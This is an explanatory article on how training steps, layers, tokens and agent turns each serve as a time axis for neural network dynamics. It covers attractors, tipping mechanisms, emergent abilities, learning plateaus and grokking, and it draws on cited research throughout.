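# Training steps, layers, tokens and agent steps as the time axis of neural network dynamics

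## What makes a neural network a dynamical system, and what can serve as its time?

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how one state follows from another. Common examples are a pendulum and the number of fish in a lake each spring. Neural networks also fit the definition, and researchers have borrowed many terms from dynamical systems theory, such as attractors, bifurcations and phase transitions, to describe how networks learn and behave.

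A pendulum has only one time, but a network that processes language has at least four possible time axes, or indices along which its state changes. Its weights change from one training step to the next, the signal inside it changes from layer to layer, and the text it produces grows token by token. When the network runs as a chatbot or an agent, the conversation or task also advances turn by turn. A report that a model "suddenly switched" from one behaviour to another could refer to a change along any of these axes.

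### Tokens, layers and weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model predicts the next token from the entire context, which is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the context into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds to each position's vector a weighted average of information from its own and earlier positions, with more weight on those that match it better. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, computes an output from each position's vector separately and adds it to that vector. *From Approximation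 to Emergence* (2026) writes a layer as two additions, U = H + attention(H) and then H′ = U + MLP(U), where H holds the vectors of all positions. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, its value at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

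After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampler draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the context, and the whole computation runs again. The sampling temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the first has a logit 2 higher than the second. The sampler draws the first token 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the token with the highest logit approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

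The layers do all this with weights, millions to billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same while the model runs. To train the model, an optimizer takes a small random batch of text and measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss). It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Each such move is a training step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

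### States, rules and attractors

A system's state at a given moment must include enough information to determine what follows, or at least the probabilities of what follows. A pendulum's state includes both its angle and its angular velocity, because a pendulum at a given angle could be swinging left or right. The update rule maps the state at one step to the state at the next, and the resulting sequence of states is a trajectory.

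Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses a toy case that can carry most of the remaining vocabulary. The state is a single number u, and the system is gradient descent on the loss (u² − 1)²/4, a landscape with valley bottoms at −1 and +1 and a hump at 0. With step size η the rule is

u ← u − η(u³ − u).

Take η = 0.1 and start at 0.5. The next values are about 0.54 and 0.58, and the sequence creeps up towards 1. At exactly 1 the rule returns 1, so 1 is a fixed point. So is 0, but a start at 0.01 drifts away from 0 and a start at 0.99 closes in on 1. An attractor is a set of states to which nearby states return under repeated use of the same rule, and here −1 and +1 qualify while 0 doesn't. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. For starts that aren't too far out, the positive numbers belong to the basin of +1 and the negative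 ones to the basin of −1. (Once the step size passes 1, the valley bottoms stop attracting anything. That is a change in the rule and not in the state.)

The toy system is also autonomous, meaning its update rule is the same at every step. The definition of an attractor depends on this. If the rule differs at each step, no single rule is applied repeatedly, and it becomes unclear what nearby states are supposed to return to.

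Real networks have states of thousands to billions of numbers, so researchers work with summaries. A coordinate is a number computed from the state, such as a projection on a chosen direction. An order parameter is a coordinate whose value shows which regime the system is in, as the sign of u indicates which valley the toy system is heading for. In the toy case, u is also the entire state, so it predicts the next step. Coordinates of a language model almost never predict the next step. A coordinate can separate refusals from compliant answers very cleanly and still leave out most of what determines the next state.

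### The grid of positions and layers

A transformer's residual-stream vectors form a grid, with one column per token position, in reading order, and one row per layer, counted from the bottom. Each vector depends on the one directly beneath it and, through attention, on the vectors to the left of that one. Information therefore moves up the layers and only from earlier positions to later ones. It doesn't move down while the model is only reading text, so what layer 10 computes at position 5 can affect layer 11 at position 5 and later, but not layer 3 at any position.

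During generation, information from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the sampled token. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes how the top-layer vector at one position gives the probabilities for the next token, the sampler draws a token, and that token enters the bottom layer at the next position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17, while the vector that produced it holds hundreds or thousands of numbers.

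This layout causes some inefficiencies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when an attention head in a low layer needs a result that earlier positions computed only in higher layers, it has to compute that result again. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment on two-step questions in which models resolved the first step in too late a layer for the remaining layers to finish the second. Feeding the vector from the later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of those failures.

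They also ran their own test of the limit on depth, in which two-layer models had to track the result of applying a series of permutations to five objects. An ordinary transformer, even with eight times the basic amount of training, solved series of up to 6 permutations and did no better than chance on series of 12 or more. A model of the same depth, in which each position also received the previous position's output probabilities as input, solved every length up to 16, the longest used in training. The models were tiny (about 2 million parameters) and the task is artificial, but theory predicts the same failure for any fixed number of layers once the series gets long enough. A single pass through the layers has a fixed number of sequential steps, so a longer chain of reasoning has to continue across tokens.

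### Four update rules

Each time axis has its own update rule. Most of these rules are standard, and different research communities wrote them down separately. Farid calls three of the axes (layers, training steps and generated tokens) "clocks" and puts them into one notation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Farid, who works at a company called Leo AI, discloses that an AI assistant helped with the literature search, drafting and experiment code. The experiments ran on a two-core CPU and used a one-block transformer trained for the purpose, GPT-2 small, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, and Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, so the measurements may well not carry over to models hundreds of times larger. The update rules are more reliable, since they restate how transformers and optimizers work and don't depend on the experiments. The paper doesn't cover episodes,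 so the fourth rule below comes from the literature on agents.

For layers, the rule is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ).

Here xₗ is the residual stream after layer l at all positions, a whole row of the grid, and fₗ is what the next layer's attention and MLP add to it. The state has to include every position because attention moves information between them. The weights and the input tokens stay fixed, and there is no noise, so the same input gives the same trajectory every time. The subscript on f indicates that each layer has its own weights, which makes the system non-autonomous. The trajectory stops after 6 to about 100 steps.

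Such a system may not have attractors. Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, rewrite each layer as a step of relaxation towards a target state. The target depends on the layer's weights, so it moves at every step, and they conclude that a network of finite depth is not guaranteed to settle on it. They study networks that solve equations from physics, not language models, but their argument requires only finite depth and separate weights for each layer, and an ordinary transformer has both. Farid also holds that, on this axis, concepts that depend on long-run behaviour, such as attractors, must be replaced by finite-time versions.

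For training, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Pₜ ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ).

The weights θ move against the gradient of the loss L on the current batch B, by an amount that the learning rate η sets. P is a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient. Plain gradient descent leaves it out, while Adam, a widely used optimizer, builds it from running averages of past gradients and their squares. Farid names the weights as the state, which is enough for plain gradient descent. For Adam, the state must also include the running averages, because two runs with identical weights but different averages would take different next steps. The noise comes from the random choice of batch, so the rule becomes deterministic if every batch contains the full dataset. The rule is usually non-autonomous, because engineers change the learning rate on a schedule and sometimes change the data. The published checkpoints of the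 Pythia models run up to training step 143,000, while the smallest model has 6 layers, so the training and layer axes of one network can differ greatly in length.

For tokens, the rule has two parts:

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ)/T), and then sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁).

The state sₙ is the whole context, z(sₙ) is the vector of logits that a full pass through the layers computes from it, T is the temperature, and ~ means "drawn at random from". Software normally keeps the earlier columns of the grid in memory to avoid recomputing them, but the tokens and the weights determine those columns, so they add no information to the state.

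This rule is the same at every step as long as the weights and temperature stay fixed. The state, however, grows by one token each time, so it can never return to an earlier value. Strictly speaking, then, a model that repeats one sentence forever isn't in a loop. Only the recent part of its context repeats, so Farid treats claims about loops as claims about recent tokens. The rule for whole contexts doesn't change as the context grows, but a rule for only the last twenty tokens would, because what follows them depends on everything before them. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper, which at one point calls the process non-autonomous because the context keeps growing.

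Episodes need a rule with something outside the network in it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual form. At turn k the environment is in a state eₖ, and the model receives an observation oₖ that shows only part of it. The model then produces an action on the basis of the history so far, and the environment responds:

aₖ ~ π(· | o₁, a₁, …, oₖ), and then eₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | eₖ, aₖ).

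The symbol π stands for the model together with its sampler, and P for the way the environment reacts. For a coding agent, the environment is a computer with files and running programs. The state of the episode has to include the state of this computer as well as the context, because two agents with identical contexts can get different results if a file differs between their machines. Noise now comes from both the sampler and the environment. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and otherwise fails because of a slow network or a system error, regardless of what the model wrote.

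Within a reply, the context can only grow. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that between turns, the surrounding software may build the next context by its own rule, and may summarise, select or drop earlier material. An instruction can therefore disappear from the context between turns, which never happens under the token rule above.

Conversations fit this scheme a little awkwardly. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates text from structured actions such as tool calls, and in its formalism text leaves the environment unchanged. That seems right for an agent that writes out its reasoning between commands. In a chat, though, the environment is the user, whose next message depends heavily on what the model has just written, so the text has to count as an action.

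All the axes except training are nested. One turn usually contains many token steps, and each token step contains a full pass through the layers. Training produces the weights used in all of these steps, and those weights stay fixed while the model generates text.

| Time axis | State | Update rule | What stays fixed | Source of noise | Usual number of steps | Same rule at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
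| Training step | Weights and optimizer memory | Move the weights against the rescaled gradient | Architecture, form of the loss | Random choice of batch | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Usually not: learning rate and data change |
| Layer | Residual stream at all positions | Add the output of the layer's attention and MLP | Weights, input tokens | None | 6 to about 100 | No: each layer has its own weights |
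| Token | The whole context | Sample a token and append it | Weights, temperature | Sampling | Tens to many thousands | Yes, as a rule on whole contexts |
| Episode step (turn or action) | Context and outside world | Model acts, environment responds, software builds the next context | Weights, usually the tools | Sampling and the environment | A few to hundreds | Only if the environment and the software keep to the same rules |

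### "When did it switch?"

A chat model might comply with or refuse a request, such as one for instructions on opening a locked door without the key. If someone notices that the model switched between complying and refusing, they might ask when it switched. The four answers below, which use invented numbers, could all be true of the same model.

The developers sent the same request to a series of training checkpoints and sampled a hundred replies from each. The model refused five times at step 2,000 and ninety-five times at step 2,400, switching around step 2,200. The prompt and temperature stayed the same, and only the weights differed.

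It switched at layer 14 of 24. A researcher took one checkpoint and one pass over the request, and decoded a provisional next token from the residual stream after each layer. Up to layer 13 the front-runner was "Sure", and from layer 14 on it was "Sorry". This switch is over before the model has produced a single word, and it will happen in the same place each time the same input goes through. (How much such a provisional reading reveals about the computation, and how much about the decoding method, is a further question.)

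One reply switched at the thirtieth token. In another, the sampler drew "Sure" first, and the reply continued with a sentence about types of lock before changing to an apology and a refusal. If we sampled again with the same weights and prompt, the reply might change earlier or not at all.

The model refused three times, then complied at turn 4 after the user uploaded a tenancy agreement for the flat. The upload changed the context from outside the network.

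None of these answers can replace another. The switch at step 2,200 can't appear in a log of the conversation, because the weights stayed the same throughout. "Layer 14" applies only to one particular context. After the upload, the same layers receive a different input, so "Sure" may stay ahead through the last layer. The measured quantity also differs. Across checkpoints it is the share of refusals among a hundred samples, and across layers it is the gap between two scores. A single reply has no refusal rate, only a point where the wording shifts, and in the conversation somebody has to label each turn as a refusal or not.

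## Does a switch change the network's state or the rule that moves the state?

Saying that a model switched at training step 2,200, or at the thirtieth token, specifies when the switch happened but not what changed. The state may have moved while the update rule stayed the same, or the rule may have changed and made the old behaviour impossible. Researchers call both events transitions, and they also use the word for a few other things.

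The toy system from gradient descent, with its valley bottoms at −1 and +1, is enough to separate them. As its step size shrinks, the rule becomes a differential equation, to which we can add two terms:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h + noise.

Here h is a constant push, to the right if positive, and the noise is a series of random kicks of intensity D (formally, √(2D) times white noise). The state x moves like a ball in thick syrup through a landscape of height x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx. At h = 0, the landscape has two valleys, or wells, separated by a hump that rises 0.25 above their bottoms.

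### Four ways to switch

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts abrupt changes in the climate and similar systems by cause: a bifurcation, noise, or an input that changes too fast. The paper calls a system open if its course depends on outside inputs, as the ball's course depends on h.

We can produce a bifurcation by starting the ball in the left well, without noise, and slowly raising h. The landscape tilts to the right, and the left well gets shallower and moves from −1 towards −0.58, while the hump approaches it from the other side. At h = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, the well and the hump meet and the well disappears. The ball then rolls to the only remaining well, near 1.15. Lowering h to 0.3 restores the left well but doesn't bring the ball back. The ball returns only if h falls below about −0.385, where the right well disappears.

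Noise can move the ball without any change in the landscape. Keep h at 0 and add the kicks. Most of them push the ball a little way up the slope and it rolls back, but occasionally enough kicks in one direction carry it over the hump. Kramers' law gives the mean waiting time when the noise is weak compared with the barrier. Here it comes to

(2π/√2) · exp(0.25/D),

where the √2 reflects how sharply the landscape curves at the bottom of the well and at the top of the hump. That is about 660 time units for D = 0.05 and about 98,000 for D = 0.025, so halving the noise makes the wait some 150 times longer. In more than one dimension, the shape of the pass also matters, and a broader pass shortens the wait, as *Kramers' law* (2011), a mathematical review, points out. Farid simulated this same double well with 400 particles at each noise level and estimated a barrier of 0.23 from the escape times,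 close to the true 0.25.

An input can also cause a switch by changing too fast, even if none of the values it passes through would remove a well. In our example h can't do this alone. At x = −0.58 the pull to the left is 0.385, so as long as h stays below that, a ball in the left well can't get past this point, however abruptly h changes. But suppose the input slides the whole landscape to the right at speed r, with the ball starting in the right well. The ball's position y relative to the landscape then follows dy/dt = y − y³ − r, which is the old equation with −r in place of h. Up to r = 0.385 the ball trails behind the bottom of its well but keeps up. At higher speeds it slips over the hump into the well behind, even though the landscape's shape never changes. Ashwin and colleagues work through similar cases and warn against mistaking them for an ordinary bifurcation, since the well remains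 and the state just can't follow it.

Their classification doesn't include a slow passage past a saddle, which can look just as abrupt on a plot. If the ball starts at 0.000001, barely to the right of the hump, with no push and no noise, it takes about 11.5 time units to reach 0.1 and then 3 more to reach 0.9. The plot shows a plateau followed by a jump, but the ball was in the basin of +1 from the start and the rule never changed. In more dimensions the hump becomes a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others, so a trajectory can approach from far away and stay near it for a long time before leaving. Farid describes such plateaus in training curves, along with a related effect called a ghost, in which a trajectory still slows down where a well has just disappeared. With h only 0.001 above the threshold, the ball takes more than 70 time units to get from −1 to 0,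 compared with about 5 at h = 0.5.

Real cases can mix these causes. A push of 0.5 removes the left well, but if the push ends after 4 time units, the ball is still to the left of 0 and rolls back. Ashwin and colleagues also allow for bifurcations that have no effect because the parameter passes through them too quickly. Noise can also cause a switch before the bifurcation. At h = 0.2 the barrier on the left is down to 0.08, and with D = 0.025 Kramers' formula gives a mean wait of about 150 time units, compared with 98,000 at h = 0. If h rises slowly enough, noise will therefore almost always push the ball out long before the well vanishes.

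Ashwin and colleagues used a climate model whose only state variable is the average temperature of the ocean surface to show that one system can tip in all three of their ways. In one run, a slow decline in incoming sunlight made the warm state disappear. In another, random fluctuations drove the temperature out of the warm state while every parameter stayed fixed. In a third, they shifted the parameters for the reflectivity of ice from one setting to another, and the temperature recovered when the rate constant of the shift was 0.18 per year but ran away when it was 0.19. The cause also matters for predicting a tip, because a well usually flattens as a bifurcation approaches and the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers have proposed as an early warning. Noise and fast inputs can tip a system without this loss of stability, so there may be no warning to detect.

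### State on one axis, parameter on another

In the double well, x is clearly the state, and h helps define the rule that moves the ball. In a network, the same quantity can be either, depending on the time axis. The weights are the state in training time, but they help define the rule in token time and layer depth. Every training step therefore changes the state on the training axis and the rule on the others.

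Suppose that h is a quantity the weights determine, that x describes the text during generation, and that training raises h from 0.38 to 0.39 over a hundred small steps. On the training axis, this is ordinary motion of the state: the weights change gradually while the optimizer follows the same rule as before. On the token axis, the rule that moves x has lost an attractor, which is a bifurcation. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither is more fundamental. Whether training does this to actual language models is an empirical question. The opposite is also possible. The weights might cross a barrier into another basin of the training loss, a major event on the training axis, while the rule for generating text changes in detail but keeps all its attractors.

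Farid describes the weights as a slow variable and generation as fast dynamics at frozen weights, since one training step changes the network's computation only by an amount proportional to the learning rate. This arrangement is standard in dynamical systems. However, the ball sits in its well while h drifts, whereas the experimenter restarts generation from the prompt at each checkpoint, so no text produced under the old rule carries over and remains in an old well.

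The fresh start also means that behaviour can flip between checkpoints without a bifurcation. A ball that starts at −0.3 rolls to the left at h = 0. At h = 0.3 the hump has moved to −0.34, so the same start lies on its other side and the ball rolls to the right. Both wells exist in both cases, but the boundary between their basins has moved past the starting point. A refusal rate that jumps between steps 2,000 and 2,400 is as consistent with this shift as with the loss of an attractor.

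The context is similarly the state when time is counted in tokens, but a fixed input when time is counted in layers. Sampling a new token therefore advances the state in token time and changes the fixed input for the next pass through the layers.

| Quantity | In training time | In layer depth | In token time | In episode time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | State | Parameter | Parameter | Parameter |
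| Context | Outside input (training text) | Fixed input | State | Part of the state |
| Sampling temperature | No role in ordinary pretraining | No role | Parameter | Parameter |
| Learning rate | Parameter | No role | No role | No role |

### Time and control parameters

A control parameter is a quantity that somebody sets from outside, such as h or the sampling temperature. A plot of behaviour against a control parameter can look exactly like a plot against time, with a flat stretch, a steep rise and another flat stretch. But the curve of where the ball settles for each h comes from many runs, one for each value of h, while the curve of x against t comes from a single run.

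Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, applied one method to both sorts of axis. It starts from a grid of values, such as a series of temperatures. At each midpoint between neighbouring values, they compare the L nearest values on the left with the L nearest on the right. They sample thousands of ten-token continuations at every value. Because a language model assigns a probability to any text, they can calculate for each continuation x how likely it is to come from the left group rather than the right:

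P(left | x) = P_left(x) / (P_left(x) + P_right(x)),

where P_left and P_right are the average distributions of the two groups. Each continuation then scores 2P − 1, with P the probability of the group that it really came from, and the average score is the dissimilarity. It is 0 if the groups write identically and 1 if every continuation gives its group away. If a model answered "True" 90% of the time on the left and 10% on the right, and "False" otherwise, the dissimilarity would be 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64. A peak along the grid marks a candidate transition. The attraction of the method is that nobody has to choose an order parameter in advance.

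The first experiment varied an integer in a prompt that asked whether the integer was larger than 42. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters, produced a clear peak at 42, while models without instruction or chat tuning gave a flat line. When the prompt was just the bare number, all the Pythia models tested had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The probable cause is the Pythia tokenizer, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two.

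Next they varied the temperature. For one prompt, the smallest Pythia model had peaks near 0.02 and 0.5, which they interpreted as boundaries between frozen, sensible and random text. The upper peak may reveal little about language models, because it also appeared in a trivial model that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores all the other words. They therefore suggest calling it a crossover instead of a phase transition. The peaks' positions depended strongly on the prompt.

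Finally, the paper compares Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart (it calls the steps epochs). The outputs changed most at the very start of training. With L = 6, there was another peak around step 80,000, at about the same time as a rapid change in one layer's attention weights. With L = 1 and very short prompts, there were peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, but these came from isolated checkpoints where the outputs changed severely, then returned close to their earlier distribution at the next checkpoint. These brief changes aren't switches between two lasting behaviours, and averaging over a larger L removes them.

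Only the checkpoints form a time axis, because training reaches step 43,000 by continuing from the weights of step 42,000. The run with the integer 43 doesn't begin where the run with 42 ended, so the integers could go through the model in any order with the same result. Temperature stayed fixed within each run of this scan. If it varied while the model was writing, it would become part of the dynamics, as a time-dependent input of the kind that Ashwin and colleagues study. The dissimilarity measures only how much the outputs differ between neighbouring values, so a peak doesn't identify the cause. A lost attractor, a shifted basin boundary or a differently encoded prompt can each produce one.

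Model size is the control parameter that people most often treat as if it were time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and the trend among the smaller ones wouldn't have predicted it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts one of the best-known cases, in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Saying that the ability suddenly appeared treats a difference between separate models as a change over time. The figures don't show whether the largest model learned addition abruptly or gradually during its own training.

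### How sudden is sudden?

Even along a real time axis, how fast a change looks depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. A change spread over steps 50,000 to 100,000 fills half of a linear axis that ends at 100,000, so it looks gradual. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000, it fills 6% of the width (log₁₀ 2 is 0.30, out of a total of 5) and looks abrupt. Early changes look slower on the logarithmic axis, where steps 10 to 100 fill a fifth of the width, compared with less than a thousandth on the linear axis.

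Comparing the length of a change with the time spent before and after it removes part of the problem. With D = 0.05, the ball waits hundreds of time units and crosses in a handful, and that ratio is the same in seconds or hours. Taking the logarithm of time changes the ratio, because it shrinks late intervals relative to early ones. Training also has no obviously correct measure of time. If the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, a step of plain gradient descent moves the weights a tenth as far for the same gradient. Late transitions therefore look sharper when time is measured by accumulated learning rate than when it is measured in steps.

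Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, asked whether transitions would appear on a linear training axis. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays letter by letter and tracked, among other things, the length of its words and the number of correct and incorrect ones. These measures shifted together early in training, where the loss curves showed no visible change. This is some evidence that a logarithmic axis isn't always the cause of a jump, though it comes from one very small model and one small body of text. The choice of measures may also explain part of the shift, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so a steady improvement in letters can produce a much steeper rise in correct words.

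### Do thresholds create the jumps?

The same doubt applies to the literature on emergent abilities. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that for a given task and model family, the apparent jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, if a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and errors are independent, then raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they rescored GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition by the number of wrong tokens, the curves became much smoother. They also found, using more test questions, that small models scored above chance, which earlier tests had been too coarse to detect.

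Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also noticed that some of the smoother plots had a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks small, so the way performance is measured and plotted can hide a jump as well as create one. Neither objection justifies inferring an abrupt change inside the model from a steep accuracy curve, and that inference was the main target of the original criticism.

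Jumps that remain under a continuous metric provide better replies. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. The same was true under two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities. These results do come from training, but the horizontal axis is the loss, which typically falls slowly late in a run. A narrow interval of loss may therefore span many steps, so a tipping point in the loss needn't be sudden in training time.

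Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose a different account in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, revised in February 2026. Most scaling curves use a single training run at each model size, but Zhao's group trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, varying only the random seed (which sets the initial weights and the order of the data), and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A curve drawn from one seed could look smooth or abrupt, depending on which cluster each run fell into.

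To test a model closer to a real language model, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further with 80 random seeds on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, nearly all runs scored close to zero. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored about 25% or higher. The two clusters at 10% remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). Much of this jump is the model learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, a modest capability.

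The result has a close analogue in the double well. If the ball's starting points are drawn from a standard normal distribution and there is no noise, each ball clearly ends up in one well or the other. The share that ends up on the right still rises smoothly with h, from about 50% at h = 0 to 58% at h = 0.2 and 63% at h = 0.3. Zhao and colleagues also found that the split into clusters appeared abruptly, once the addition models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. This resembles a second well appearing, but clusters of results at the end of a finite training run haven't been shown to be attractors.

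Two other findings in the survey by Berti and colleagues seem to conflict but are compatible. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp thresholds in both model size and the proportion of biographies. Below the critical proportion, a model memorised almost nothing, even after thousands of exposures to each fact. The thresholds remained when performance was measured by validation loss. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed scores for thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. If different models improve abruptly at different sizes, the average over a large and varied population will still be smooth. Both findings concern control parameters, so neither directly shows how fast a capability arrives during a single training run.

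Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that the shape of an accuracy curve can't establish whether an ability is emergent, whichever metric one uses. They ask for a small set of internal variables that predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Berti and colleagues adopt this argument and say that most of the 137 abilities that researchers catalogued as emergent in 2022 remain untested by this standard.

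## Which switches happen over training steps?

A switch that happens over training steps is stored in the model's weights, so it carries over to each new conversation until further training undoes it. It can affect any prompt, though not necessarily all of them equally. A change within one conversation isn't on this axis, because the weights stay fixed while the model generates text. Training may well have made a model prone to give in after several requests, but the change from refusal to compliance still happens in the conversation.

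Much of the evidence for sudden jumps in ability comes from comparing separate models of different sizes. Plateaus followed by jumps are also common within a single training run, and they can occur in a network with only two weights.

### A plateau and a jump from two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b. Training should bring the product ab to a target s. With the loss (ab − s)²/2, gradient descent in very small steps follows

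da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, neither can move much. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. The time u takes to get from u₀ to u₁ is

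t = (1/2s) · ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

For s = 1, a start at 0.001 reaches the halfway mark at time 3.45, and a start at 0.000001 reaches it at 6.91. (With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 training steps.) The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.20 in both cases. A smaller start therefore lengthens the plateau but not the jump, although the jump will look more sudden after the longer wait.

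The training rule never changes in this example. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle, near which the sum of the weights grows and their difference shrinks. The plateau is a slow passage past this saddle and involves neither noise nor the loss of an attractor. Most of the progress is barely visible in the loss curve. By time 4.6, the run that began at u = 0.000001 has reached u = 0.01, ten thousand times its starting value, while the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49. The logarithm of u rises in a nearly straight line through the whole plateau.

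A dataset usually contains many relations between inputs and outputs, some stronger than others. For suitable starting weights, Saxe and colleagues showed that a linear network learns each relation independently, at a speed proportional to its strength s. A relation of strength 0.25 that also starts at 0.000001 reaches its half-way mark at time 24.9 and takes 8.8 time units to rise, so a network that learns it alongside one of strength 1 goes through two plateaus. Simulated linear networks with small random starting weights came close to the formula. A nonlinear network on the same task also came close, though Saxe and colleagues thought this probably depended on the task.

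Other mechanisms produce curves with the same outline. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) compare three existing theories, which disagree about the basic cause. In one, plateaus come from saddles and similar regions that arise because neurons are interchangeable. In another, which includes the work of Saxe's group, they come from differences in the strength of relations in the data. In the third, which covers very wide networks that stay close to their starting weights, they come from the eigenvalues of a matrix that doesn't depend on the correct outputs. Berthier's group also proposes a scenario for wide nonlinear networks whose output weights learn much faster than their input weights. Such a network learns the constant part of the target function, then the linear part, then the quadratic part and so on, with each wait longer than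 the last. The group proves this in special cases and otherwise relies on numerical solutions and heuristic arguments.

### Grokking

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that comes long after a network has learned its training examples. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens before the jump by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the full training set at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy took about 10,000 steps to follow.

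The finished network turns each number into a set of angles, like the positions of hands on five clocks that run at different speeds. It combines the angles for a and b using trigonometric identities, then scores each candidate answer c by a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)), with one term for each speed w. The right answer gets the highest score. Knowing this, Nanda's group went back over the training run with two measures. Restricted loss is computed from only the components of the logits that belong to the five speeds, so it falls once the clock method starts to work. Excluded loss is computed on the training examples with those components removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

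The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 steps. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell sharply only between steps 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute the delay to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The clock method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks didn't grok. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same order of events in a network that learned a different group operation. Its mechanism formed between epochs 2,200 and 87,000, and the test loss dropped only after that.

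As in the two-weight network, the visible jump happened without any change in the training rule. The data, learning rate and weight decay all stayed the same. Restricted loss makes the hidden progress visible, but calculating it requires knowing the five speeds, which Nanda's group learned from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually build such progress measures by analysing the mechanism at the end of training and then looking for it in earlier checkpoints. This method can explain a jump afterwards, but Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when one would happen.

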